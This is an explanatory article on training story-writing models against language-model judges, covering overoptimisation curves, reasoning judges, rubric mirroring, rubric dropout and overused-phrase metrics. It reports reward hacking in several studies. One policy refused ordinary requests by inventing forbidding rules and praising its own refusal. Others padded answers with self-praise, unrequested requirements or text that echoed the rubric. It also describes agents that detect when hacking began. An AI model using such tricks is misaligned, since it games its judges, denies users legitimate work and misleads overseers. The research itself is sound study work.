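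The consistently high scores suggest that unfamiliarity with this kind of text isn't the whole explanation. If the scores were arbitrary, some of the nonsense should have done badly. More likely, the judges reward mythological names, bodily violence and abstract nouns, even in meaningless text, because these features are common in writing that critics take seriously. The experiment didn't test this directly.

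Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved in the tests, told AFP that such text can bypass a model's rational judgment, but he doubted that people are very different. Having human readers rate the same passages would help show whether he is right.

### Did OpenAI train GPT-5 to please other models?

OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as a better writer than its predecessors, with "literary depth and rhythm", as Fortune (2025) reported at the launch. That same month, Heilig published an earlier version of the experiment. He argued that the results arose because OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models rate highly, rather than text that people find coherent.

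The high ratings were measured, but the claim about training is inferred. That claim holds only if OpenAI used scores from model judges to reward GPT-5's prose, and those judges already rated this kind of prose highly. The ratings GPT-5 gives after training can't establish either point.

The odd prose has other possible explanations. In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user on OpenAI's forum complained of a story in which a courier "winked like delivery guys do when they pretend they know your whole life". The user guessed that the sampling temperature was wrong. This setting controls how often a model picks less probable words, and too high a value produces strange phrasing. It could explain GPT-5's odd writing, but not why GPT-5 gives high marks to nonsense that Heilig supplied. A third possibility is that GPT-5 learned its style and its taste from the same texts, so that neither caused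 the other.

Heilig's explanation is still plausible, because it describes what reinforcement learning would do with such a judge. Researchers outside OpenAI could test part of it by training an open model on GPT-5's ratings and checking whether its stories drift towards the same kind of nonsense. They would need new test phrases to measure the drift, because GPT may now recognise Heilig's. After the August publication, he noticed GPT describing some of them as a "literary experiment" and suspected that someone at OpenAI had adapted the model to recognise them. The phrases could also have entered its training data from his published work.

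## What happens as training continues, and does a stronger judge help?

When a policy trains against a fixed judge for long enough, its writing usually improves and then gets worse, even though the judge's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 on general instruction-following and found formulas that fit the rise and fall. Newer experiments found the same pattern in fiction, and several also tested whether a larger judge, or one that reasons before its verdict, can prevent the decline.

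### The shape of the curve

The formulas relate quality to d, the distance the policy has moved from the model it started as, measured as the square root of the KL divergence between the two. Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which the model writes n texts and the judge picks one. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, but a larger n moves the chosen texts further from what the model typically writes.

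Best-of-n sampling: quality = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: quality = d × (a − b × log d)

Quality here is the reference judge's score minus the starting model's score, so zero means no improvement. The constant a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the judge's errors pull it down later. The team fitted separate values for each method. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives:

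| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 5, and by d = 10 the gain is gone. These values are only illustrative, and real best-of-n sampling doesn't get nearly that far, since even picking the best of 60,000 texts gives a d of about 3.2. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update builds on the last. In its formula, quality also declines more slowly after the peak, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak's d rather than twice.

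Random errors in the judge's scores can't explain the decline. Suppose true quality and random noise follow bell curves with the same spread, and each score is their sum. Texts that score two points above the mean are then, on average, only one point above it in quality, but higher-scoring texts are still better on average. For quality to fall, the judge's errors have to get worse as the texts move away from its training data.

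Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might break down once models could actively manipulate a judge. They thought the GPT-3 models in their experiments were too weak to do this.

### The decline in fiction

Stories can start to get worse early in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write stories of about 1,000 words. The judge was the same small model with a grading prompt, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the reference judge. Opus's scores for the stories rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps.

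Ye and Benton also trained the policy directly on Opus's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points out of 100. When they trained it with the weak judge, Opus's scores rose by only about three points, 8% of that gain, before declining. Even with Opus as the judge, training beyond roughly a hundred thousand stories led to mode collapse, and the researchers had to choose when to stop.

The largest set of fiction runs comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (32B) as the reference judge, using 21,000 pairs from LitBench, the dataset of Reddit stories. It agreed with the vote-based labels on 79% of held-out pairs. They then had it label more pairs of human-written stories and trained proxy judges of 0.6B to 14B on those labels.

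The policies, which had 0.6B to 8B parameters, learned through online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the proxy picks a winner, and training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had already found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits this family of methods.

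Raychev and colleagues rated successive versions of each policy on the Elo scale, best known from chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. One 4B policy, trained with a 4B reasoning judge, peaked at 803 at step 320 and was down to 501 by step 460. According to the reference judge, the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time. Meanwhile, the policy's rating from its own training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. (The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, so only the directions are comparable.)

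The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the same policy had a rating of 577 ten steps before the end and the curve comes from a single run. But a developer watching only the training judge's scores would have seen steady progress throughout.

### Larger judges and more data

Gao and colleagues tested judges from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger judges had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

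Larger judges also helped in fiction. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy with judges that answer directly, its peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4B judge to 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. (These ratings come from a larger comparison than the 803 and 501 above, so they aren't comparable with them.) Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where 8B did slightly better than 14B.

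A highly rated version could still write repetitive stories. In the run with the 4B policy and the 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version opened with the same line. The reference judge, which read only two stories at a time, could not detect the repetition.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports longer experiments run at Meta and Yale. They used general instructions instead of fiction, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. The non-reasoning judges, built on Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 14B, scored each response from 0 to 9. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but every policy ended in severe reward hacking, and most received the maximum score from the judge used to train them.

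Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that larger judges held up better than smaller ones from the same model family, but could do worse than smaller ones from another family. Wang trained small models on school mathematics problems, with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. A 7B judge from the Qwen2.5 family rejected 84% of wrong answers before training and 53% late in training, losing 37% of its rejections. Against the same policy, a Llama judge of about the same size lost 67% and an OLMo judge lost 85%.

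The answers that the judges wrongly accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The policy's accuracy on new problems did not improve under any of the judges. Similar failures would be harder to detect in fiction because a story has no final answer to check.

More training data for the judge helps too, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much quality a developer can gain by optimising against a judge:

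largest gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data, and K is how far the policy may move, measured as KL divergence. Raising M from a thousand to a million doubles log M but increases the largest gain by only about 40%. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further adds no benefit and risks exploiting the judge.

The formula closely matched results from experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons on mixed chat prompts. Those experiments picked or reweighted texts that a model had already written, so the formula still needs testing on policies trained against the judge.

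### Can a KL penalty prevent the decline?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, worked like stopping early. It made the policy settle sooner but didn't change the reference score at any given distance from the start. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the judge in a similar way each time.

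One explanation, from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that the penalty limits the damage but the policy still maximises the same faulty score.

Limiting reward hacking can still be useful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty worked fairly well when the researchers tuned its strength for each model, but that regularising the training gradients worked better, particularly with weak reward models.

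Restraining the policy tightly also limits how much it improves. In DPO, a higher β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002 in a short fiction experiment, the policy's peak reference rating rose from about 380 to more than 1,100. The tightest setting had mainly prevented the policy from improving by the reference judge's standard. Those runs lasted only about 260 steps, so they don't show whether the loosest setting would have led to a worse decline later.

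### Judges that reason first

Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason through a story before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly, using eight matched combinations of policy and judge size. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of human-written stories at every size, but in seven of the eight combinations, the direct judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating. The average gap was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained by direct judges also declined less after their peak, losing an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained by reasoning judges.

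The ranking is less certain than it appears from the "seven of eight" result. Only five of the eight gaps were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings, and that uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. When a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the best stories from two of the combinations, it chose those from the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

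Liu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Policies trained by their 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b, while those trained by non-reasoning judges collapsed. The improvement was slow until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, when scores rose sharply.

One such policy, an 8B Llama model, had stopped doing what users asked. In about 100 examples that the team read, it consistently refused the request, cited a rule it had invented to forbid that request, and added an assessment praising the refusal as correct. When asked for an essay on good habits, for instance, it responded that it wasn't allowed to write essays. The reference judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal top marks.

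The judge's instructions already included a warning about text designed to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to catch it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In a test on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each model's response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 8B model scored 89.6% on the creative writing subset, ahead of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% with a different approach. It added requirements the user had not set and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as part of the request.

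These policies went much further than the lighthouse example, which was a real story followed by a flattering note. The first of these policies produced self-praise without doing the task. This may be the kind of manipulation that Gao and colleagues expected to break their formulas.

Policies that started from two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard, so deception on this scale was not universal. A person would notice a refusal immediately, which makes this exploit one of the easiest to catch by reading the outputs.

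### How far do the two studies conflict?

The studies disagree on which kind of judge leads to higher reference scores, but they differ in almost every other respect as well.

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short fiction | General instructions |
| Reference judge | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, answers directly | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first |
| How the reasoning judges learned | Reinforcement learning on verdicts | Imitating the reference judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning |
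| How the policies learned | Online DPO on pairs | Mostly GRPO on scores from 0 to 9 |
| Length of policy training | About 460 steps | Up to 1,200 steps |

How the reasoning judges were trained probably matters most. Liu and colleagues also trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the reference judge's reasoning. Policies trained with those judges hacked them, much as other policies hacked the non-reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues trained all their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, so the two sets of results agree on this point.

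Ye and Benton's fiction experiments support the same conclusion. They trained one judge to reproduce Opus's full written assessments and another to predict only its scores. Both judges received the same amount of data and regular updates. The policy began to exploit the score-only judge within 200 steps of every update. With the judge that wrote full assessments, the policy improved as much as it did when trained on Opus directly.

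A judge trained to copy a reference judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses. A policy that learns to exploit the copy could then exploit the original too, which would explain why gpt-oss-120b gave such high scores to refusals. This could also explain part of Raychev and colleagues' result, since their reference judge answered directly and was trained by supervised fine-tuning, like the direct judges that did well. In both studies, the judges that did best were those trained to work most like the reference judge. Neither team tested this explanation, and a shared model family may add to the effect in the fiction runs.

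Training length could explain some of the remaining differences. The fiction runs ended well before the step at which scores jumped in Liu and colleagues' experiments, though the steps weren't the same size. The direct judges in the fiction runs might also have failed if training had continued.

Neither study shows whether reasoning or direct judges produce better fiction. It would help to repeat the fiction experiment for longer, with a reference judge that reasons and proxies that learn from its reasoning. People would need to read the resulting stories, because Liu and colleagues' results show that text no reader would want can get a high reference score.

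### What accuracy on fixed pairs can predict

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of text pairs with known labels, which takes far less compute than a training run. But a judge can agree with a careful reader on most pairs and still make the policy worse when used in training. Suppose a policy writes four stories, and the judge and a careful reader both score them.

| Story | Judge's score | Judge's advantage | Reader's score | Advantage × reader's score |
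|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 | −6.00 |
| 2 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 7.5 | −3.75 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.5 | +1.5 | 6.3 | +9.45 |

The judge and the reader agree on the order of four of the six possible pairs. Ye and Benton show that a small training step changes the reader's average score roughly in proportion to the sum of the products in the last column. Here the sum is −0.3, so the step makes the writing slightly worse. The judge's only serious mistake was to overrate story 4, but training reinforces that story more than any other.

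The calculation also has to use the current policy's stories, because a fixed test set stops representing what the policy writes as training continues. Ye and Benton found that agreement between their proxies and Opus fell as training went on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the problem with a simple numerical example in which a reward model starts out accurate on the policy's outputs but quickly loses accuracy as the policy changes, and the true reward rises and then falls.

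Several of the experiments in this area show how little a small difference in accuracy can mean:

- One of Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% accurate after 300. The less accurate version trained the better policy.
- Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the reference judge on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9 if it had learned from the reference judge's reasoning and 85.1 if it hadn't. Policies trained by the first kept gaining reference score, while policies trained by the second ended in ordinary reward hacking. A 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, higher than either, and its policies hacked it too.
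- In Wang's experiments, a 3B Qwen judge and an 8B Llama judge were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. The Qwen judge then lost 82% of its rejections and the Llama judge lost 67%.

Accuracy on fixed pairs can still rule out very poor judges, and Ye and Benton found that it helps choose between judges built in the same way, such as two versions of a grading prompt. Across Wang's 12 combinations of policy and judge, policies generally fooled the more accurate judges less.

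Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predict which reward models will do well in best-of-n sampling, where the writing model itself doesn't change. For reinforcement learning, the paper found that it also matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same line of models.

The test pairs should resemble what the policy will write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared how well two measures of a reward model's accuracy predicted which model would improve the policy most. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set, and its correlation with improvement was negative. A developer choosing a fiction judge would therefore learn more from pairs of the policy's own stories than from a general benchmark, and would need to collect new pairs as the stories change.

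## Do written rubrics solve the problem?

When a judge gives a story a single overall score, a developer can't tell what earned it. A rubric replaces that score with narrower questions, such as whether the dialogue sounds like speech. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get nearly verifiable criteria for prompts that have no verifiable answer. The judge usually answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the share it says yes to, by weight:

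reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

A rubric's narrow questions are meant to leave less room for a judge's general preferences and to let developers see which criteria the policy is satisfying. But a rubric doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself, as the near-perfect scores in Motwani and colleagues' fiction run showed. The detailed evidence on how policies exploit rubrics comes from medicine and science.

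### Rubric mirroring

Rubric mirroring means announcing or imitating the qualities a rubric lists without achieving them. The writing model can learn to do this without seeing the rubric, as long as wording that resembles the criteria earns higher scores.

Suppose a judge scores a story about a widowed lighthouse keeper on three criteria of equal weight:

1. Sensory detail makes the setting vivid.
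2. The keeper's actions reveal her grief.
3. She makes a choice that costs her something.

An honest attempt might read:

> The kettle had boiled dry and the kitchen smelled of hot tin. Marta set out two cups, put one back on its hook, and carried the other up to the lamp. Below, the supply boat sounded its horn. There would not be another before spring. She trimmed the wick until the horn stopped.

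A passage that mirrors the rubric might read:

> The lighthouse was alive with vivid sights, sounds and smells. Marta never spoke of her grief, but her every action revealed it. Now she faced a choice that would cost her everything. With trembling resolve, she chose.

| Criterion | Honest passage | Mirroring passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail | The smell of hot tin, the horn | The words "sights, sounds and smells" |
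| Grief in action | She puts back the second cup | A statement that her actions reveal it |
| Costly choice | She lets the last boat before spring leave | A statement that she chose, but not what |

A careful reader would give the honest passage three out of three and the mirroring passage zero. A judge that matches words to criteria could give the mirroring passage all three points and the honest passage only the first, because the words "grief" and "choice" never appear in the honest one. Training would then favour the mirroring passage.

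Related tricks have appeared in other tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites instruction-following work in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *AMARIS* (2026), which describes a system for revising rubrics during training, gives its model a sample lesson that a "wit" criterion is prone to "sarcasm hacks".

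Developers can look for such weaknesses before training. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) includes a prompt for generating an answer that would force a judge to mark yes on every criterion, without echoing the rubric. If the resulting story is bad, developers need to revise the rubric.

### Judges that accept unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated the problem of judges giving credit for criteria the text doesn't meet from the problem of rubrics omitting something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and others used the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

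A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. The three models come from different families, although OpenAI made both GPT-5.4 and the two training judges. Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three models.

| Training judge | Rejected in medicine | Rejected in science |
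|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the later apparent progress was therefore false. Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine, the share rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The figures for the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, are harder to interpret. In a separate test, it matched human experts' pass and fail labels about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits that it gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

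The team sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds, which were almost equally common:

- **Partial answers (36%).** The criterion had several parts, and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without its required support.
- **Loose matches (29%).** The answer was on the right topic or used a related idea, but didn't make the required point.

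The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges. Two of the types, accepting loose matches and accepting partial answers, should also occur when judges grade fiction. The mirroring passage succeeds through loose matching, and a judge checking for an ending that is "surprising but inevitable" might accept a partial answer, an ending that is only surprising.

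A medical answer should state its advice, but a story often works by leaving things out. A judge told to credit only explicit statements might grade medical answers more accurately, but it would miss the meaning of Marta's second cup. It would also reward the policy for writing "her every action revealed it".

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse text. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

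| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding faults. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the content criteria to 42.5%, while the share it satisfied of the criteria for correctness and avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which fit almost any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are correlations, and the team didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

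The comparison without the rubric also used criteria. The researchers asked the panel to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This favoured the original model, so the 78.4% partly reflects the researchers' priorities, although most patients would probably share them.

Rubrics don't always lead to longer text. In an instruction-following experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) that used expert-curated criteria, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while responses became a third shorter.

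Omissions are likely to be a bigger problem in fiction than in medicine, because criteria for whether a scene goes on too long, whether the ending follows from the story or whether a reader would care are much harder to write than criteria for vivid imagery, a distinctive voice or emotional depth. A policy can add more of each of those last three. Rubrics can include some faults. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a "Pitfall" category for common mistakes, and Rajendhran and colleagues' fiction rubric also deducted points for faults.

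But whether something is a fault in fiction often depends on the story. Explaining a joke usually ruins it, though it can suit a narrator who habitually explains his jokes. A judge that reads one story at a time also can't detect repetition across stories, so it can correctly mark "surprising ending" as met in a hundred stories with the same twist.

### Finding out when hacking starts

Methods for detecting reward hacking are hard to test on an ordinary training run because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by deliberately building a weakness into the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature in the text, so the researchers can track the ordinary score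 and the bonus separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions in eight runs, each with one planted preference. They dated the start of hacking to the step where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring texts with the feature had passed set thresholds.

| Planted preference | Onset in instruction-following | Onset in health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
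| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | Step 68 |
| A fixed format | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The order seems to depend on whether the feature accompanied good answers early in training. The favoured words were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. The odds of finding self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so the ordinary score initially worked against it. If this holds for fiction, policies should exploit a judge's preference for rich vocabulary sooner than one for self-praise, because rich vocabulary appears more often in good stories. However, six runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

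The planted preferences also affected writing outside the training tasks. The original model scored 4.5 on WritingBench, but after health training it scored 4.1 without a planted preference and 3.3 with the preference for self-praise. The damage does not always show up on other benchmarks. The instruction-following policy that learned self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

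Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent to detect hacking from the training log, which includes the prompts, rubrics, texts and total scores. They did not tell it what they had planted. The agent compares early texts with late ones, guesses which feature is spreading, counts how often it appears and narrows down the step where the rise began. The best version's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because it was 82 steps late in one run.

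Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found hacking in all six runs, but its average error was between 33 and 70 steps, depending on the model it used. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help.

Comparing texts over time should also help with fiction, where stock openings and plots are visible only across many stories. But a blessing or a favoured word is easier to count than a drift towards sentimentality. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

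Mahmoud and colleagues tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

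The method assumes that a policy writes well when it can see the rubric. With a story rubric, the policy might mirror the criteria instead, and a shrinking gap would then mean that it was learning to do so without seeing them.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that late in training their policy filled its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists. Many rubrics contained generic criteria such as "well-organized", so one template could earn points on many questions. Fiction rubrics often apply the same criteria to every story, which gives stock devices the same advantage.

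The team's remedy is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers to a prompt in that step face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The 8-billion-parameter model had these average reference scores late in training:

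| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline and hardly changed the best score a policy reached. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when the team dropped half the criteria. In medicine, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none, and giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did even worse.

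The reasoning behind criterion dropout also shows where it might fail in fiction. Suppose one story leads its group by three points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both stories lead by 1.5 points on average, but the first story's lead has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 0.87 for the second. Noisy rewards are harder to learn from, so dropout should make a model slower to learn tricks that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

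The mirroring passage about Marta scores on every criterion, so its reward would be as steady as the reward for a story that really was better all round. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would drop none from her rubric. Longer rubrics give the method more criteria to choose from, but some may repeat others.

If three criteria all cover imagery in different words, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the reference scores further in both domains. Neither version can add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that such methods leave a rubric's defects unrepaired, and proposes repairing them before training.

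### Rules against praise and self-justification

Some developers write criteria that target the exploits directly. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes two such rules for the judge, which is Kimi K2 itself. The "Initial Praise" rule forbids opening a response by complimenting the user or the question. The "Explicit Justification" rule targets any part of a response that argues "why the response is good" or claims that the response did what the user asked. It doesn't cover plain descriptions of the content. For tasks with explicit instructions, Moonshot also added a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed them.

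These rules should work well for fiction, because a story rarely needs to open by complimenting the reader or close by assessing itself. The second rule would catch the note at the end of the earlier lighthouse story. It might not catch praise in the narrator's voice, such as "it was a silence more eloquent than any speech", which a judge could read as description.

The rules can also have side effects. The Kimi report warns that its rubric may favour confident-sounding responses, partly because the rules discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong". In fiction, a judge that applied these rules too broadly could mark down a story whose narrator doubts his own memory.

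In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined texts with unusually high rewards, sorted the exploits into recurring patterns and wrote a separate rubric against them for later stages. If a text fails a check for reward hacking, their system can also cancel its points from every other criterion.

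A veto is stronger than a deduction. If the mirroring passage earns three points and loses one for including claims about its own quality, it still beats an honest passage that earned one. With a veto, it gets nothing. But a mistaken veto would also remove a good story's entire reward.

Huang and colleagues report that the defence prevented sudden jumps in reward and made longer training possible. The finished model scored 81.9 on a creative writing benchmark, up from 77.8, but that gain reflects the whole training method, not the defence alone, and a language model graded the benchmark.

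The same project includes a rubric for a "Plain Narrative" style, with short, plain sentences, restrained emotion, concrete detail, and no clichés or overly polished prose. The paper's example of the result is the trained model's answer to a question about when it had felt most alive. The answer is titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back" and begins with an alpine wind that "ceased its whisper". One sample can't show how often the model wrote this way, but a judge could easily count the whispering wind towards the rubric's criterion for evocative sensory detail.

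## How is overused phrasing measured?

A phrase like "whispering wind" becomes a verbal tic only if the model uses it in many answers, which can be checked by counting. A program can search thousands of stories for a phrase in seconds, and unlike a language-model judge, it has no preferences for the writing model to exploit. But a raw count means little without a comparison, and the choice of comparison can change the result completely.

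### The overuse ratio

The basic measure divides how often a model uses a phrase by how often people use it:

overuse ratio = rate in the model's text / rate in human text

If a model writes "barely above a whisper" 40 times per million words and people write it twice per million, the ratio of the model's rate to the human rate is 20. A ratio of 1 would mean the model uses the phrase as often as people do. Dividing by the human rate keeps ordinary words like "the" off the list, since people also use them constantly.

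A phrase with a high ratio can still be rare. One used 40 times per million words appears about once in every 25 stories of 1,000 words. A word that rises from 500 uses per million to 2,000 has a ratio of only 4, but it appears an average of about twice per story.

The ratio is also unreliable for phrases that people rarely use, because a tiny denominator makes the ratio very large even if the phrase appears only a few times in the text being tested. In sample output from *slop score* (2026), a small text-checking tool, "flickered" has a ratio of about 5,756, based on 42 uses. The pair "heavier like" has a higher ratio, 7,364, based on five uses.

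### Which human text?

The same phrase can look like an obsession or a normal part of the genre, depending on whose writing the researchers compare it with. Here is the whisper again, with invented rates for three kinds of human text:

| Human text | Uses per million words | Ratio for a model at 40 per million |
|---|---|---|
| News and web pages | 2 | 20 |
| Published novels | 16 | 2.5 |
| Amateur romance | 50 | 0.8 |

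*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared the words in models' stories with wordfreq, a software library of word frequencies in general English. "Muttered", "nodded" and "whispered" were each among the most overused words for more than two-thirds of the models. But novelists also use those words far more than journalists do, so part of the measured overuse comes from comparing fiction with general English.

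For phrases, the team used a closer match, a mix of Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. But most of those books are old, so a phrase that became common only recently will look overused compared with them.

Comparing a model's output with newer human text can hide overused phrasing, because the same phrasing may have become more common in that text. *Slop Guard* (Tramel, 2026) cites data from EQ-Bench, Paech's benchmark project, in which "delves" became 25 times as common after 2023. Suppose a model uses the word 50 times per million words, and the rate in the comparison text rises from 1 to 25. The ratio falls from 50 to 2 although the model hasn't changed. Some of the newer text may have been written by language models, and some by people who have picked up the word. Researchers often avoid this problem by using only text from before ChatGPT, but that baseline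 gets older every year.

### The Antislop fingerprint

Paech and colleagues used the ratio to profile each model, and they call the profile a slop fingerprint. They had each model write stories for a large set of prompts and removed function words, so that "voice barely above a whisper" became "voice barely whisper". Then they ranked the remaining words and phrases by overuse and kept the top 120 words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases.

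A phrase counted only if it appeared in responses to at least three prompts. Without this rule, a name repeated throughout one long story, such as "Tiber", could rank near the top of the list.

For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, these were some of the highest ratios in 2,000 stories:

| Word or phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
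| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

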